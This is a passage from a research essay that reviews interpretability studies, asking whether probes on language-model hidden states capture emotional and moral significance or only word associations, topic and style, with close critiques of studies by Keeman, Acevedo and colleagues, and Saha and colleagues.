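For single verbs, the moral scores correlated strongly with the word associations, as the summed-associations explanation predicts. Longer phrases are harder to explain with a plain sum. "Kill time" got a positive score and "kill people" a negative one, although "people" is hardly a more unpleasant word than "time". But even this result doesn't require sensitivity to word order. One of the encoder's two versions averages word vectors, which discards their order, and its later layers can still learn that "kill" and "time" together are harmless.

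In a later study, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues looked for a moral direction in BERT. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions and took the direction along which the resulting vectors varied most. It accounted for 25.6 per cent of the variation, compared with 12.1 per cent in the older sentence encoder, and scores along it correlated with people's moral judgments. But they had chosen the verbs using the 2019 findings, which came from a method that sorts verbs by pleasant and unpleasant associations. The direction could therefore represent general pleasantness.

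The same study asked 29 students about actions with and without context, and found that context changed their answers. That result was almost guaranteed, because the analysis tested whether the absolute size of each change differed from zero, and absolute changes can't cancel out. BERT's direction gave a more informative result. It scored having a gun negatively in every context the study describes, as a word detector would, though the students' answers to those questions were similar.

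All these studies predate current language models, so they don't show that current models only sum word associations. But they show that a system can recover a lot from those associations alone, so a successful probe is weak evidence that a model represents anything more.

### What each version predicts

The three explanations and a model that reads the whole sentence should respond differently to changes in a text:

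| Change | Word detection | Summed associations | Topic detection | Reading the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove emotion words | Signal disappears | Signal weakens | Little change | Little change |
| Rearrange the same words | No change | No change | Almost no change | Changes if the meaning does |
| Add "not" | No change | Same shift in every sentence | Almost no change | Shift depends on what "not" applies to |
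| Change only a number | No change | Same shift in every sentence | No change | Shift depends on what the number counts |
| Use new contrast words | Fails | Works if they have similar associations | Works if topic still goes with the label | Works |

The most common test is to remove emotion words, but this only rules out the possibility that the model is detecting those words. Keeman's emotional texts avoid emotion words, and each is paired with a neutral version about the same people and objects. The two versions still differ in vocabulary. For example, a story about a theft within a family mentions a "withdrawal" where the neutral version mentions "deposits".

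Keeman ran VADER, a program that scores sentiment mainly by adding up fixed values for words, on both sets. None of the strongly positive or negative words it found named an emotion, but they included "death", "died" and "wrong". Keeman's test statistics imply that VADER scores a randomly chosen emotional text as more negative than a randomly chosen neutral one about 69 per cent of the time. A small neural network trained to recognize emotion in context, which can use more than word values, rated the emotional text as more emotional 73 per cent of the time.

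Keeman rightly argues that VADER is picking up the events in the story, not leaked emotion words. VADER also gave negative scores to several of the positive emotions, so it wasn't tracking which emotion a text evokes. But summing word associations can work without emotion words. Adding up words did nearly as well as the network at the simple task of telling emotional texts from neutral ones.

Rearranging words is a stricter test because "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so their word associations add up to the same total. If a probe scores them differently, the difference can't come from the words alone. It could still come from a shallow cue, such as which noun comes last, so a good experiment would also vary the sentence pattern.

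Negation separates the explanations through a comparison of differences. Suppose "cruel" counts −3, "kind" +3 and "not" −1, and the other words count zero. Then "She was not cruel" scores −4 and "She was not kind" scores +2, which is the wrong way round. Whatever values one chooses, a sum predicts that

[score("not cruel") − score("cruel")] − [score("not kind") − score("kind")] = 0

A model that combines "not" with the word after it should make the first difference positive and the second negative. A model could also pass by memorizing common pairs such as "not kind", so some test sentences should put the negation far from the word it affects, as in "Nobody who had worked with her would have called her kind". Researchers also have to decide what they expect the probe to detect. "She did not betray her sister" doesn't describe a wrong, but it is still about a moral matter, so the negation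 should hardly change the output of a probe for moral subject matter.

A changed score in the painkiller template from Sofroniew and colleagues isn't conclusive by itself, because large numbers may simply be more common in alarming texts. One could test this by using the same numbers where more is better, as in "Rescuers pulled {X} people out alive", and where more is worse, as in "Rescuers pulled {X} bodies from the rubble". If the score were only a sum of word associations, going from 2 to 200 should change it by the same amount in both sentences. If the score improves in one and worsens in the other, the model must be combining the number with what it counts.

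Using new contrast words prevents success by detecting specific words, but summed word associations can still succeed if the kinder sentence always has the more pleasant word. The test is harder when the kinder sentence has the less pleasant word. In the pair about the last loaf, for example, giving it to the "hungry" stranger is kinder than giving it to the "wealthy" one, but "hungry" is arguably the less pleasant word. Topic detection also helps little with minimal pairs like this, because both sentences are about giving bread to a stranger.

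### Don't models learn all meaning from word associations?

There may be no real difference between word associations and meaning. Caliskan and colleagues took their results as support for the distributional hypothesis, the view that the contexts in which a word occurs capture much of its meaning. Bryson, one of those colleagues, went further in the comments on the Princeton CITP post, writing that the meaning of a term "is exactly the expectations you have for its use". On that view, a model that has learned how people use "betrayed" has learned what betrayal means, so it makes no sense to ask whether the model represents the meaning or just the associations.

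Earlier in the same comments, Hal Daumé III accepted that "doctor" is correlated with being male, but he couldn't see gender as part of what the word means. The experiments don't depend on settling this dispute over the word "meaning". How a model learned something is a separate question from what it computes when it reads a sentence.

GloVe and a large language model both learn from patterns in text, but they can learn different things, just as one pupil might memorize the answers to a list of sums while another learns to add. Giving the pupils a sum that isn't on the list would show the difference. Adding up GloVe vectors gives the same result for "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog", whereas a language model can compute something different for each. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does so for moral or emotional weight.

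There is some reason to expect a language model to track who did what to whom. It has to predict the next word, and whether a dog bit a man or a man bit a dog affects whether a doctor or a vet comes next. But sad stories usually contain sad words, so in most ordinary text a model could get roughly the right emotional tone by adding up the emotional associations of the words, and still do well in training.

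The reply also accepts that the meanings of words are a real part of significance. A model that responds to "betrayed" has learned something true about how people use the word. It is still unclear whether the model responds to the betrayal itself when the words alone are misleading.

### Vivid prose and machine-written stories

Some confounds have little to do with word associations. Emotional texts tend to be vivid, with a coffee going cold or papers thrown across a floor, while neutral ones are often flat because little happens in them. A probe trained to tell the two apart could be detecting vivid description rather than emotion.

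Keeman controls for this with vivid but unemotional texts about things like a lathe machining brass or a ship navigating coastal waters. In the earlier study, a probe gave these texts 0.04 and emotional texts 0.999, so description alone didn't produce a high score. But the control texts also leave out human stakes and relationships, and the neutral twins, which do include people, may be less gripping. A probe that detected gripping stories about people would therefore give both kinds of control low scores and the emotional texts high ones. Ruling this out would require vivid stories about people in which nothing emotional happens, such as a detailed account of two colleagues assembling a bookcase.

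Style is another problem, especially when researchers use a language model to write the test texts. Sofroniew and colleagues, who derived their emotion directions from model-written stories, warn that such stories may favor stereotyped or explicit expressions of emotion. A model asked to write about grief might keep mentioning empty chairs and unworn coats, and a probe could learn to detect those images instead of grief. If a model wrote the emotional texts and people wrote the neutral ones, the probe might only be detecting who wrote them. Human writers have habits too, and Keeman wrote all the texts in *AIPsy-Affect* alone. A partial remedy is to train the probe on one writer's texts and test it on another's, using both emotional and neutral texts from each.

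## Are grammar and meaning separated inside language models at all?

Emotional and moral significance are parts of meaning, so it helps to know first whether models separate grammar from meaning of any kind. Research on this began with grammar. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for parse trees in the hidden states of ELMo and BERT. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the work, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" stands right next to "was" but is four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is one link away. The probe is a matrix *B*, trained so that

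|*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)|² ≈ number of links between word *i* and word *j*

where *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the hidden states of the two words. A suitable *B* existed for both models but not for simpler baselines, such as ELMo's word vectors before the network adds any context.

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that these distances don't give the type or direction of each grammatical link. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that such probes rely partly on cruder cues, such as how far apart two words are in the sentence.

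*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) compared BERT's layers and found that, on average, information about parts of speech and sentence structure appeared first, followed by who did what to whom, and then which expressions refer to the same thing. In individual sentences, higher-level information sometimes changed a lower-level decision, so BERT didn't always finish processing grammar before it began processing meaning.

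### Averaging away meaning, or grammar

Acevedo and colleagues tested whether one kind of information remains when the other is removed, which a difference in depth doesn't show. They used DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and repeated the main experiments on two much smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b.

The researchers used Gemini to generate 2,098 sentences of six to ten words that follow 96 templates, each a fixed sequence of parts of speech. Each sentence has a twin with the same template but an unrelated meaning, and twins share only about a tenth of their words on average. They then had chatbots paraphrase each sentence in English and translate it into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish.

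One of the originals is "We must carefully observe the rules", which consists of a pronoun, a modal verb, an adverb, a verb, an article and a plural noun:

| Relation to the original | Examples |
|---|---|
| Same template | We can barely see the stars; You could neatly arrange the items; She will kindly assist the newcomers |
| Paraphrase | The rules must be followed with care |
| Translation | Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas (Spanish); Wir müssen die Regeln sorgfältig beachten (German); Kurallara dikkatle uymalıyız (Turkish) |

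Averaging the vectors of the same-template sentences should cancel most of their meanings and keep what the template contributes, because stars, items and newcomers have little in common. Acevedo and colleagues call this average the syntactic centroid, *S*. The average over the six translations is the semantic centroid, *T*. It should keep the meaning and lose most of the word order, because German and Turkish put the main verb last and Spanish does not. Neither average includes the original sentence, and *T* also excludes the paraphrase.

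They remove grammar from the original's vector by projecting out *S*, which subtracts only the part of the vector that lies along *S*. They remove meaning by projecting out *T* in the same way. If a sentence and its paraphrase both had almost nothing along a centroid, subtracting the whole centroid from both would make them look more alike by giving them a new component in common.

### Comparing neighborhoods

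The similarity measure doesn't ask how close a sentence is to its twin. It asks whether the originals and the twins are arranged in the same way. Suppose the nearest original to "We must carefully observe the rules" is some sentence *A*. The researchers go to the twin of "We must carefully observe the rules", rank all the other twins by their distance from it, and note the rank of *A*'s twin. They do this for every sentence, in both directions, and compute

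similarity = 1 − 2 × average rank / number of sentences

If the two arrangements are unrelated, the average rank is about half the number of sentences and the similarity is zero. If the nearest neighbors always correspond, the similarity is almost 1. With about 2,000 sentences, a similarity of 0.7 means an average rank of about 300. That is far better than chance, but the nearest neighbors often don't correspond.

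In DeepSeek-V3, similarity between twins exceeded 0.7 in every layer when the researchers joined the token vectors end to end, and 0.4 when they averaged them. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it dropped clearly only at the last layer. Randomly paired sentences had a similarity of about zero in every layer. Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b behaved similarly, except that paraphrase similarity peaked much earlier in Gemma and then dipped.

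Removing *S* made twins much less similar, and removing *T* did the same to paraphrases, mostly in the middle layers. Removing centroids that belonged to other templates or meanings generally reduced similarity less. However, in the middle layers, when token vectors were joined end to end, removing the wrong template's centroid also reduced similarity a lot. Acevedo and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The evidence that *S* captures a particular template is therefore weakest in the middle layers, where meaning is clearest.

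### The asymmetry

Removing meaning damaged syntax less than removing syntax damaged meaning. Removing *T* affected twins about as little as removing a randomly chosen semantic centroid. Removing *S* reduced the similarity of paraphrases most in the central layers, though the similarity stayed well above chance. Removing the wrong template's centroid reduced it less.

Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing meaning leaves a sentence's grammatical structure intact, but removing grammar may also remove information that meaning depends on, such as a noun's position relative to a verb.

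Another possibility is that *S* contains some meaning. Every sentence in the template of "We must carefully observe the rules" has a modal verb, so they are all about what somebody can, will or must do, and averaging them won't cancel that shared meaning. A good paraphrase keeps the "must", so removing *S* could make a sentence and its paraphrase less alike by removing part of the meaning they share. The same applies to past-tense templates, whose sentences all describe something that has already happened.

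The two halves of the comparison also use different vectors. The researchers removed meaning from joined token vectors and grammar from averaged ones, in each case choosing the type of vector where it makes up a smaller share of the total. The finding that removing meaning did no harm would be stronger if it also held for averaged vectors.

A further experiment complicates the asymmetry. The researchers trained a linear probe to identify a sentence's template, and separately checked how often a sentence's true paraphrase was among the three closest of all the paraphrases. The percentages are for the best layer:

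| Model | Test | Nothing removed | Meaning removed | Grammar removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Template | 85 | 85 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Paraphrase | 85 | 66 | 90 |
| Qwen2-7b | Template | 82 | 82 | 1 |
| Qwen2-7b | Paraphrase | 91 | 66 | 92 |
| Gemma3-12b | Template | 86 | 86 | 1 |
| Gemma3-12b | Paraphrase | 55 | 42 | 64 |

Here removing grammar doesn't harm meaning. It makes the right paraphrase slightly easier to find, perhaps because the paraphrases deliberately differ in structure from the originals, so grammar made them harder to match. Mismatched centroids had small effects on both tests. Each number comes from a single run, so the smaller gains could be noise, but none of the three models shows the harm found with the neighborhood measure. The asymmetry therefore seems to depend on how one measures meaning, and it is too early to treat it as a general fact about language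 models.

The collapse in template accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correct template for each sentence determines which direction is removed. Ordinary erasure removes the same direction from every sentence, whereas this method removes the direction of the sentence's own template, which directly lowers its score for that template. The researchers had also trained the probe on unaltered twins. A probe trained on the altered vectors might learn to identify a template by which direction is missing, so the information may not be gone.

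The columns for the other property are more informative. Removing *T* should have lowered template accuracy if *T* contained much of the template, but it didn't. This result also addresses the concern that translations may share some grammatical representation as well as meaning. That concern is reasonable because *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes research on a multilingual version of BERT in which a single linear probe recovered parse-tree distances in every language, and because the Spanish version of the sentence about rules follows the English quite closely. But the template probe doesn't seem to depend on any grammar that remains in *T*.

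After the researchers subtracted the overall average from all vectors, the cosine between the centroids *S* and *T* was only about 0.1. Together they accounted for at most about 40 per cent of a sentence vector's squared length in the central layers. The rest could be grammar or meaning that a simple average misses, or something else.

The two components also develop at different times. In Pythia-6.9b, a model with published snapshots from throughout its training, the syntactic centroids accounted for up to about half of the squared length very early in training. The semantic centroids' share grew gradually and peaked much later.

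### What a template leaves out

A template only approximates syntax. In an example from Acevedo and colleagues, "I ate the mango with a spoon" has the same parts of speech, in the same order, as "I liked the twist in the plot", but "with a spoon" describes the eating, while "in the plot" describes the twist. The researchers checked samples from every template and found that such ambiguities were rare. But "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" also share a template, so the experiments provide little evidence about how models represent who did what to whom.

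The high syntactic similarity may also have a simpler explanation. Most words have a usual part of speech, which a model could encode in a word's vector without reading the rest of the sentence. The researchers then supply the word order themselves when they join the token vectors end to end. A template is a list of parts of speech in order, so this method could find templates even if the model had computed nothing about the sentence's structure. This explanation fits the finding that twin similarity was already high in the earliest layers, where the model has had little chance to combine words. Averaging the vectors, which removes the order, reduced the similarity but didn't eliminate it. Some of the remaining similarity could come from twins sharing the same mix of parts of speech, such as two nouns and an adverb.

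This matters more for what "grammar" means in these experiments than for whether meaning can be removed without destroying grammar. The safest reading is that the model encodes word classes and their order separately from much of what a sentence is about.

### Searching for whole subspaces

Each centroid is a single direction, but grammar and meaning might each need many directions, which together form a subspace. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for separate subspaces for syntax and meaning in three small models. They argue that two functions can use the same neurons (the individual numbers in a hidden state) and still occupy different subspaces.

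They transform each hidden state with a matrix and divide the result into a syntax block, a meaning block and a remainder. One version of the matrix can only sort the existing numbers into groups. Another can rotate the space, and the most flexible version can also stretch and skew it. If rotation separates syntax from meaning but sorting doesn't, the two use the same neurons but different directions.

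The training data consisted of 3,900 sentences, each with a paraphrase and a sentence of the same structure but different content. Training adjusted the matrix to place each sentence close to its paraphrase in the meaning block and close to its structural match in the syntax block.

For the test, the researchers took 627 other sentences and used Gemini to generate 70 paraphrases and 70 structural matches for each. One task was to find a single paraphrase among 70 structural matches, and another was to find a single structural match among 70 paraphrases. The test is demanding because a pure syntax block should rank the paraphrase last in the first task, where every other candidate has the right structure.

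The syntax score compares how well the two blocks find the structural match:

syntax score = (syntax block's accuracy − meaning block's accuracy) / syntax block's accuracy

The meaning score is the same for finding the paraphrase, with the blocks swapped. Zero means that the two blocks do equally well, and 1 means that the wrong block never succeeds. For Pythia 410M, counting a search as successful if the match came first or among the first ten, the scores were:

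| Permitted change | Syntax, first | Syntax, top ten | Meaning, first | Meaning, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting only | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Rotation, stretching and skewing | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

Sorting the neurons separated the two functions poorly, and most of the separation came from rotation. With the most flexible matrix, the structural match ranked first in the meaning block only about a sixteenth as often as in the syntax block. The paraphrase still ranked first in the syntax block about a third as often as in the meaning block. The same matrix gave somewhat higher meaning scores in the smaller Pythia 160M (0.80) and the larger GPT-2 XL (0.79), so the leakage between blocks varies by model.

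These scores are ratios, so they don't measure how often either block succeeded. A syntax score of 0.94 could mean that the two blocks succeeded 80 and 5 per cent of the time, or 8 and 0.5 per cent.

Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the paraphrases often share words with the originals. In their examples, every paraphrase of a sentence about libraries contains "library" or "libraries", and nearly all mention books. A block that only detected vocabulary could pick out such a sentence from 70 about other things. They consider the syntax result more striking because structural matches rarely have the same words in the same positions. But the examples include "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Birds communicate through songs in their throats when nesting", which share "through", "their" and "when". Both sentences are also about what animals do with their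 bodies. The study doesn't include a baseline that uses only word counts, which would show how much of either score depends on vocabulary.

The paper does include good controls, but only for images. Shuffling the labels for an image model reduced its separation of content from artistic style to about zero. The method also failed, as it should, to separate the content of a digit image from the digit it showed. These controls show that a flexible matrix doesn't automatically produce a separation, but the separation in Pythia could still come from shared vocabulary rather than sentence structure.

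Saha and colleagues also did not remove either block from a language model to see how its output changed. They did run that test on small networks trained to judge either the motion or the color of a stimulus. For each kind of evidence, a single direction accounted for about 77 per cent of the variation in strength, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing a learned 15-dimensional subspace for motion cut accuracy on motion by about 39 per cent and barely affected accuracy on color. So removing one direction may have little effect even when the network depends on the information that direction represents.

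### From meaning to significance

Both studies support a partial separation between grammar and meaning, though "grammar" may be little more than word classes and "meaning" may include a lot of vocabulary. Neither study varies emotional or moral weight separately from the rest of a sentence's meaning. When Acevedo and colleagues remove the meaning of "We must carefully observe the rules", they remove the obligation along with the rules and the care. A large drop in similarity therefore can't show whether the model had encoded the obligation in *T*.

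Their result plausibly extends to significance. A translation of a sad sentence is normally sad too, and a faithful paraphrase of an accusation is still an accusation. If the model encodes this significance as part of what translations have in common, *T* should contain some of it, and removing the grammar should leave it mostly intact.

But this inference could be wrong. Emotional weight might be in the large part of the vector that neither centroid captures, and some of it might depend on grammar. Acevedo and colleagues asked Gemini to avoid questions and commands, so the original sentences can't be used to test whether "Get out of my house" is hostile partly because it is a command. They also asked it to avoid proper nouns, which excludes the names that often indicate religion or ethnicity. The sentences were limited to ten words, which leaves little room for a story that is sad without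 using sad words.

A direct test would need to vary grammar and sadness independently. One of the study's templates produced "He wrote a long letter yesterday", and it could also produce "He buried a young child yesterday". With such pairs in many templates, researchers could check whether a probe for sadness still works after grammatical information is removed, and whether a probe for the template still works after information about sadness is removed. The sadness probe could still rely on words like "buried" and "child", so the test would also need sad sentences made of ordinary words.

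## Do models register emotion when no emotion word is present?

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman tested language models on emotional texts made of ordinary words. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, and a man's photograph next to a small urn. Most readers will recognize grief, although the text never names a feeling.

Probes on the models' hidden states could tell emotional texts with no emotion words from neutral texts almost perfectly, and they could identify which emotion was involved nearly as well. This rules out the simplest word-association explanation, that the models only detect emotion words. It is much weaker evidence against the possibility that the models add up the emotional associations of other words, or that they detect the topic.

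### The texts and the models

The study covers eight emotions from a scheme by the psychologist Robert Plutchik: ecstasy, admiration, terror, amazement, grief, loathing, rage and vigilance. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote four texts for each emotion on each of three topics, 96 in all, and 96 neutral texts on the same topics. A comparison set of 80 crowdsourced texts, ten per emotion, does contain emotion words like "devastated" and "furious". No panel of readers checked which emotions Keeman's texts evoke, so the "correct" emotion for each is the one Keeman intended.

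Keeman used the base and instruct versions of Llama with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and Gemma with 9 billion. The base models had been trained only to predict text, and the instruct models had been trained further to follow instructions.

Each prompt asked for the emotion in a text and ended with "Answer:". The probes read the hidden state at that colon, just before the model replies. The prompts also included two solved examples containing emotion words, but removing them made almost no difference in the smallest instruct model. Because the prompt asks about emotion even without the examples, the experiment doesn't show whether a model registers emotion when it processes text for another purpose.

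### What the probes could read

One kind of probe detected whether a text was emotional or neutral, and another named the emotion. Detection reached an AUROC of about 1.000 in all six models, within the first 9 to 38 per cent of their layers. The table shows the layer where this happened and the AUROC for naming, including tests in which the probe trained on one set of texts and was scored on the other:

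| Model | Detection peaks at layer | Naming, with emotion words | Naming, without | Trained with, tested without | Trained without, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B instruct | 4 of 16 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama 1B base | 6 of 16 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama 8B instruct | 3 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Llama 8B base | 4 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
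| Gemma 9B instruct | 4 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 9B base | 5 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

Scores for naming the emotion were 1 to 7 points lower without emotion words, and the larger models lost the least. Keeman compares these scores with a chance level of 12.5 per cent, which applies to accuracy. The scores are AUROC values, for which chance is 0.5, and they still exceed that by a wide margin.

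Missing emotion words may not be the only reason for the drop. The two sets came from different writers, and only Keeman's set spreads each emotion over three deliberately different topics. A cleaner comparison would add one emotion word to each of Keeman's texts and measure how much emotion naming improves.

The transfer tests are the study's best evidence that naming doesn't depend on emotion words. A probe that had only learned to detect words like "furious" and "devastated" would score about 0.5 on texts without them, but the actual scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94.

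In every model, probes transferred better from texts without emotion words to texts with them than the reverse, and Keeman concludes that texts without emotion words give a purer signal. A simpler explanation is that texts with emotion words are easier to classify, whatever the probe was trained on. One can allow for this by comparing each transfer score with that of a probe trained and tested on the same set. By this measure, transfer lowers the score in the 8B instruct Llama by 5.6 points in one direction and 5.0 in the other. The two drops are within about two points of each other in all four larger models, and only the 1B models show a clear asymmetry.

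### Would ordinary words have been enough?

Keeman checked the texts for emotion words, using lists of 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions, plus about 35 positive and 35 negative words. The great majority of the texts contained none. Keeman concludes that the probes can't have relied on any cue that counting words could detect.

A fixed word list can find only the words on it, so it can miss other words that tend to appear in emotional texts. A classifier trained on the words in the same 192 texts could learn, for example, that "urn" tends to appear in the emotional ones. The study doesn't measure this classifier's score, which would be the lexical floor, or the accuracy possible from word choice alone.

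Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, measured such a floor for a related task. They took 4,000 short descriptions of situations, each labelled with one of ten emotions, and trained classifiers to name the emotion:

| Classifier | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 |
| Word counts, with rarer words weighted more | 54.6 |
| Probe on a 3B Llama's word vectors, before the first layer | 54.5 |
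| Probe at layer 11 of 28 | 63.6 |

Words alone could therefore account for about five-sixths of the best probe's advantage over guessing. The hidden states sometimes added nothing for closely related emotions. The probe separated "afraid" from "terrified" 60.3 per cent of the time, compared with 61.4 per cent for word counts. It did better than word counts at separating "devastated" from "sad", with 75.5 per cent compared with 66.7.

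The floor for Keeman's texts might be lower, because some of these descriptions contain emotion words such as "scared". But it might instead be higher, because telling emotional texts from neutral ones is much easier than choosing among ten emotions.

Keeman treats early detection as a sign of a robust mechanism. But word cues would produce the same pattern, because even the earliest layers contain information about which words are present. Topic cues could also appear early, since a few words are often enough to identify a topic. In the Llama model that Bollepally and colleagues studied, naming improved through the early layers and was best from about layer 8 to layer 17, where one would expect context to contribute.

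The study's 24 vivid but neutral texts provide a partial answer. The probe gave them an average score of 0.04 at layer 10 of the smallest instruct model, and none reached 0.5, the cut-off for counting as emotional. A description of a salt flat scored highest, at 0.34. Landscapes averaged 0.11, compared with 0.003 for routine processes such as tending vines. Keeman suggests that landscapes share more vocabulary with emotional texts, which would mean that the probe responds to vocabulary to some extent.

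The comparison score of 0.999 for emotional texts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe had trained on those texts. The control also gives less support for the early-layer results than for the later ones. In this model, detection was already perfect at layer 4, but the average score of the vivid texts did not fall below 0.17 until layer 7, and it reached 0.04 at layer 10. The fall might mean that later layers distinguish emotion from similar vocabulary, as Keeman argues, or only that the probes became more confident.

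Topic is harder to rule out. Keeman tested whether each of the eight emotions kept its own pattern across topics in each of the six models, and none of the 48 results was significant after correction for the number of tests. Grief came closest to significance, in the 8B instruct Llama and the base Gemma. With only four texts per emotion and topic, the tests had at best a 40 per cent chance of detecting differences of the size observed, so these results are weak evidence against a representation of emotion, but they leave open the possibility that the models are detecting topic.

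The naming scores don't settle the question either. Keeman describes splitting the texts at random within each emotion, so a probe tested on a text about grief after a death would almost always have been trained on others about the same topic. Holding out a whole topic would be a better test of whether the probe detects the emotion rather than the topic.

There is some evidence that models confuse emotions with settings. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) analyzed a Llama model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites hidden states as sums of a few features, each meant to have one meaning. The feature that ranked highest for excitement mainly promotes words like "festival", "concert" and "camping", and the one for confusion promotes "street", "city" and "sidewalk". A probe could use features like these to identify emotions in texts without emotion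 words, as long as each emotion tended to occur in the same kinds of places.

### Clustering by text set

One of Keeman's own results seems to count against a shared representation of emotion. In four of the six models, the hidden states clustered more by text set than by emotion. The measure was the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when texts lie much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The instruct Gemma scored 0.133 for the two text sets and 0.038 for the eight emotions. The two exceptions were the 8B instruct Llama, which scored 0.091 for emotion and 0.066 for text set, and the base Gemma, which scored 0.089 and 0.072.

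Clustering by text set doesn't show that emotion words are responsible, because the sets also differ in authorship and style. The eight emotion groups would also tend to score lower than the two text sets, because with more groups the nearest other group is likely to be closer. All the scores are low, so neither emotion nor text set divides the hidden states sharply. Probes still transferred well between the sets, so they can find directions for emotion that the two sets share, even when other differences between texts are larger.

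Keeman also suggests that instruction training reorganizes hidden states around emotion. That fits the 8B Llama, but Gemma changed in the opposite direction, and neither version of the 1B Llama clustered by emotion.

### One mechanism or two?

Keeman concludes that models process emotion with two separate mechanisms. The first, "affect reception", detects that something emotionally significant is happening. It works early, doesn't need emotion words and is reliable even in small models. The second, "emotion categorization", identifies the emotion. It comes later, benefits from emotion words and improves with model size. Keeman compares this to the human brain, where, on one account, a fast pathway registers that something matters before a slower one identifies it.

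A single mechanism could explain the probe results. The comparison set contains no neutral texts, so Keeman couldn't measure detection with emotion words present and has no baseline for the claim that removing them leaves detection unharmed. Naming an emotion is also harder than detecting one, because a probe has to separate eight groups of 12 texts instead of two groups of 96.

A single representation could produce Keeman's pattern. Suppose a model placed all texts on one map, with neutral texts at one point, the eight emotions about 10 units away, and neighboring emotions 2 units apart. If noise shifted each text by about 1 unit, a probe would detect emotional texts almost perfectly but sometimes confuse one emotion with another. Emotion words could reduce the noise and help the probe name the emotion, but they couldn't noticeably improve detection because it would already be almost perfect.

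Models seem to represent both coarse and fine distinctions between emotions. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, studied seven models on 36,308 Reddit comments, each labelled as neutral or with one of 27 emotions. When they sorted the hidden states into groups without using the labels, the clearest division was into two groups, which matched positive and negative emotions with 78 to 84 per cent accuracy, depending on the model. Probes could still recover much of the finer labelling. Comments with different emotions from the same broad family, such as fear and nervousness, also landed in the same group about twice as often as comments from different families.

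The experiment shows that a broad distinction can dominate hidden states while finer ones remain readable, without a second mechanism. It doesn't refute the two-mechanism account, because the comments contain emotion words and their main division is between positive and negative, whereas Keeman's main division is between emotional and neutral.

### What the patching experiment measured

Showing that the mechanisms are separate requires changing one without changing the other. Keeman tried this with activation patching, copying the hidden state at the final colon from a run on one text into a run on another, then checking which emotion the model named.

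In the crucial condition, Keeman paired texts from the two sets that had different emotions, for example copying a state from a text with words for rage into a run on a grief text without emotion words. The reported success rate was 100 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent when both texts had the same emotion. Keeman concludes that the copied state carried a general signal that the text was emotional, which helped the model read the target text correctly.

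Whether Keeman's conclusion follows depends on how success was defined. The description of the method and the caption of the results figure both define it as a shift towards the *source* emotion. On that definition, the model moved towards "rage" while reading about grief, so the patch carried the identity of the emotion, which is the opposite of what Keeman concludes. This result is roughly what one would expect, since the model's state at the final colon may already contain much of the answer it is about to give.

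If success instead meant naming the *target* emotion, the model answered "grief". That fits Keeman's interpretation but contradicts the stated definition. Pairs with the same emotion can't show which definition was used, because "grief" is correct under both. Keeman has released the code and results, so it should be possible to check.

Even on the favorable reading, the experiment would need more controls. Patching in a state from a neutral text should not help, and we would need to know how often the model named the target emotion without any patch. The samples are also very small. The 100 per cent result comes from 17 pairs and the 87.5 per cent result from 8, so they differ by only one failure.

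### Removing layers

Keeman also ran knockout experiments, which set the output of one attention or MLP layer to zero and measured how much worse the model became at naming emotions. In the 1B instruct Llama, removing attention at layer 9 cut accuracy by 52.5 per cent on texts with emotion words and by 91.7 per cent on texts without them. On texts with emotion words, only one of the 16 attention layers caused a drop of more than 20 per cent when removed. On texts without them, 12 layers did according to the paper's results table, or 13 according to its prose.

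The larger models were much less fragile. No attention layer in either Gemma model was critical by this standard, and only two MLP layers were, both in the base model on texts without emotion words. Replacing a layer's output with noise instead of zeros gave the same overall pattern.

Keeman interprets the result to mean that emotion words provide a shortcut, while naming an emotion from a situation requires work across many layers. That is plausible, but any kind of damage usually hurts performance more on harder tasks. If detection had survived when naming failed, that would support two mechanisms, but Keeman measured only naming after each knockout.

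### A larger set of texts

*AIPsy-Affect* provides better texts for these tests but reports no new probing results. Keeman expanded the set of emotional texts to 192, each matched with a neutral one, and added 48 texts of moderate intensity and 48 that are vivid but neutral. The emotional texts cover all eight emotions in each of six topics, including financial betrayal, medical failure and inheritance.

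The emotional and neutral texts are carefully matched. In one text about rage, a man discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund, and he picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by 4 per cent and he updates a spreadsheet. The texts are 82 and 81 words long, but individual words can still reveal which one is emotional.

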